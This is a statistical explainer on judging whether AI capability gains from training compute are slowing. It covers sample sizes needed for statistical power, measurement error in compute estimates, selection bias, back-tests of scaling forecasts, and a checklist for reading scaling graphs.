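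If the slope had halved, a significant result from such a small sample would also overstate the drop. The true drop would be 0.40, but only measured drops above 0.62 count as significant, so the measured drop would be at least 1.5 times the true one.

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning a study would detect a real effect four times out of five. This requires a true change of about 2.8 standard errors. The table shows how many models a study would need from each period.

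| Spread of compute (SD, in OOMs) | Slope falls by a quarter | Slope halves | Slope falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 400 ÷ 4 = 100 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.14 | 4,800 | 1,200 | 300 |

The formula slightly understates how many models are needed when the samples are smallest. The bottom row is for models spread evenly across half an order of magnitude of compute, about the range many of the best models fell within in the years after GPT-4. Detecting a halving with that spread would take 1,200 models per period, and Ho and colleagues had 179 in total.

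With a spread of 0.5, about a dozen models are enough to show that compute matters at all, while detecting a halving of the slope takes 200 across both periods. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains this ratio. The difference in effect between two equal-sized groups has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If that difference is also half as large as the overall effect, the study needs four times the precision, so it needs 16 times the data. A graph can therefore show a clear upward trend but provide almost no evidence about whether the slope has changed.

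### Why 100 models may not be enough

The calculation assumes that compute figures are exact, scatter is equal in both periods, the relationship is a straight line in log-odds, and models are independent. Independence is the least realistic assumption. The 770 leaderboard models in Mertens and colleagues' data descend from only 211 base models, and versions of the same base model share many of its strengths and weaknesses.

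The 95th percentile of compute in the sample is 1,321 times the 5th, which implies a spread of about 0.95 orders of magnitude. With 809 models and the same σ, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.02. The published standard error, which allows for correlated errors among models from the same developer, is 0.19. Some of the gap is because adjusting for developer removes part of the variation in compute, but 809 related models clearly provide far less information than 809 independent ones.

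The scatter also depends on the benchmark. On MATH Level 5, the 90th percentile of efficiency is 186 times the 10th, which would double the number of models needed to detect a slowdown, to about 200 per period.

Mertens and colleagues tested directly whether the slope had changed. It was 0.64 in the first period. Compared with that, it was 0.13 higher in the second period (standard error 0.17) and 0.16 higher in the third (standard error 0.19). Neither change was significant. The 95% interval for the change between the first and third periods runs from −0.22 to +0.54, so the slope could have fallen by a third or nearly doubled. This is decent evidence that the slope hadn't halved by early 2025, at least for models without reasoning training, but it doesn't rule out a smaller decline.

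In an analysis that split 122 models from major developers by compute, the slope was 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the slopes are accurate, a tenfold increase in compute adds less than half as much capability in the upper half as in the lower. The difference could also come from the compute figures themselves.

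### How errors in compute flatten the line

Random errors in the capability score move points up and down, which makes the slope less certain but doesn't bias it. Random errors in compute move points left and right. They spread the same rise in capability over a wider range of apparent compute, so the fitted line is too flat. Statisticians call this regression dilution. As *Measurement error in time-series analysis* explains, the slope shrinks by a fraction called the reliability ratio:

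**measured slope = true slope × true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)**

If the true spread has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the error has one of 0.3, their variances are the squares, 0.25 and 0.09. The ratio is then 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, which lowers the estimated slope by about a quarter, from 0.79 to 0.58. An error of 0.5 would halve the slope. Adding more models with equally poor compute figures doesn't help, because the estimate becomes more precise but stays too low.

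Epoch AI treats its confidence labels as 90% intervals, which convert to standard deviations if the errors follow a bell curve. The last two columns show what would happen to a true slope of 0.79.

| Label | 90% interval | Error (SD, in OOMs) | Measured slope, true spread 0.5 | Measured slope, true spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3× | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Likely | Within 10× | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
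| Speculative | Within 31× | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

Actual errors in the compute figures may be smaller than the labels suggest, because each label describes whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain.

Worsening disclosure can therefore look like a slowdown. If the older models on a graph had "Confident" figures and the newer ones had "Likely" figures, the slope would appear to fall from 0.59 to 0.32, even if the gain from compute had not changed.

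Something similar may explain the low slope that Mertens and colleagues found for larger models. For some proprietary models, they used compute estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly seven times the top of Epoch AI's hardware-based range. Their figure for DeepSeek-V3 is more than 15 times Epoch AI's, probably because they count all the model's parameters rather than only the active ones.

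Overestimates like these stretch the right side of the graph and flatten the line there. Mertens and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they repeated their main analysis without the LifeArchitect.AI figures, but that wouldn't correct the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The slope of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that gains shrink with scale.

Errors in compute figures can also hide a real slowdown. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes that this kind of error makes a curved relationship look straighter. A graph based on inaccurate compute figures may therefore have too shallow a slope throughout and no visible bend where gains begin to shrink.

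One kind of error, called Berkson error, leaves the slope of a straight line correct on average but still reduces a study's power, according to *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*. It occurs, for example, when researchers studying radon lack a measurement for one person and use the average for the area instead. The true exposures then scatter around the recorded value, whereas with ordinary measurement error the recorded values scatter around the true one.

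Part of the error in AI compute estimates is probably of this type. For example, an analyst may assume 40% chip utilisation for every training run when the true values scatter around 40%. This error doesn't bias the slope if 40% is the right average for both small and large runs. A mistaken report about the number of chips is closer to ordinary measurement error, and many estimates contain both kinds. An analyst who knew the size of the ordinary error could correct the slope by dividing it by the reliability ratio, but for closed models that size is a guess.

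### Which models are on the graph

If a model's training compute is inferred from its benchmark scores using the old curve, the model will fall on that curve whether or not gains have slowed. Including such models alongside those with better compute figures can therefore hide much of a slowdown. Suppose the true slope has halved to 0.40, but half the new models have compute figures inferred from the old slope of 0.79. If the two halves are centred on the same point and equally spread out, the combined slope is about 0.60, which looks like a drop of only a quarter. The inferred points also have no scatter around the old curve, so they make the result look more precise than it is.

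Missing models can also bias the slope of a fitted line. This happens when models are left out because of their scores, whereas leaving them out only because they used a lot of compute narrows the range without biasing a straight line. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its notability criteria or have public documentation. One way to meet those criteria is state-of-the-art performance, so the small models in its database may be unusually good for their size.

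Suppose one group of models used ten times as much compute as another, and the smaller models appear on the graph only if they beat the average for their size. With a scatter of 0.5 log-odds, the small models on the graph score on average 0.40 higher than small models as a whole. The measured gain per tenfold increase in compute drops to 0.39, although the true gain is still 0.79. Leaving out the best closed models at the high-compute end would flatten the line further.

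Narrow compute ranges make both chance errors and dilution worse. If models are spread evenly across half an order of magnitude and the compute figures have an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, the estimated slope will average less than a fifth of the true slope.

Someone with a limited testing budget should therefore choose models from across the compute range, because testing twenty more models of nearly the same size would add much less information about the slope. Zhang and colleagues' method for choosing them favours models likely to reduce uncertainty in the fitted curve and balances the sample between low and high compute. It came close to the results from their full data with about 20% of the testing budget, and with only 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

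### Tests on models left out of the fit

A back-test avoids some of these problems by fitting a curve to smaller or older models and checking its predictions on other models. The best-known early example is Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which researchers cite as Owen (2024). It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI used scaling laws to estimate each model's prediction error from its size and training data, then fitted S-shaped curves relating that error to benchmark scores.

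When Epoch AI predicted overall scores for a tenfold increase in training compute, the average error was 6 percentage points. Scores on individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of the tasks, but much larger for a few.

An error of 6 points is small for a forecast, but it makes a slowdown hard to detect. If a model scores 50%, a tenfold increase in compute would raise its score to 69% at the usual slope of 0.79, or to 60% at half that slope. These predictions are only 9 points apart, so a single low score would be weak evidence of a slowdown. A long run of low scores from unrelated models would be much stronger evidence.

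Newer back-tests do better under controlled conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted curves to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted accuracy for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was below 3 percentage points. The fit excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because their results were too noisy. Even the largest runs used far less compute than GPT-4.

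Forecasts also become unreliable when the target model uses far more compute than the models used to predict it. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested predictions of how often models would solve problems in a given number of attempts. Useful forecasts needed a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute for one or 100 attempts, and within about 1.5 orders of magnitude for 10,000 attempts. These limits come from one set of models on one benchmark.

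Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, across release periods. On average, the share of new models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points. A flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6, so passing this test requires surprisingly little information about the slope. The researchers checked only models within the range of compute used for the fit, so their result can't show what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

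### Detecting a change over time

Another approach is to ignore compute and look for a change in yearly progress. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data. In one example, they generated 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years, with capability rising steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and dropped any scores too close to 0% or 100%. They estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, then fitted a line with one bend to the leading models.

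With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did.

But the method also found accelerations that weren't there. The false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose 20 of 100 datasets contain a real acceleration, and the method catches every one. At the average rate, it would also raise about 30 false alarms among the other 80, so three-fifths of all alarms would be false.

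Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag changes for further study, not to prove them. In the real data, they found a 1.95-fold acceleration, just short of their twofold threshold for detection.

They did not simulate a slowdown, which would probably take longer to detect because the method relies on models that set new records, and records arrive less often when progress slows. Even a correct detection would show only that yearly progress had slowed, not that the gain from compute had shrunk.

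### A checklist for reading the graph

- Check that compute is on a logarithmic axis and that the capability measure doesn't flatten near a maximum score.
- Count the separate base models in each period, not the dots. With fewer than about 100, a halving of the slope could easily go unnoticed.
- Look at the range of compute. If the models span less than one order of magnitude, the slope is probably too uncertain to use.
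- Find out where the compute figures come from. Remove any inferred from benchmark scores, and check whether the newer figures are less reliable than the older ones.
- Ask which models are missing and whether their scores would probably be above or below the line.
- Check whether training methods or the compute allowed during the test changed along with training compute.
- Remove the one or two largest models and see whether the bend is still there.
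- Look for a confidence interval on the change in slope. "No significant change" is weak evidence of steady gains if the interval also includes a large fall.
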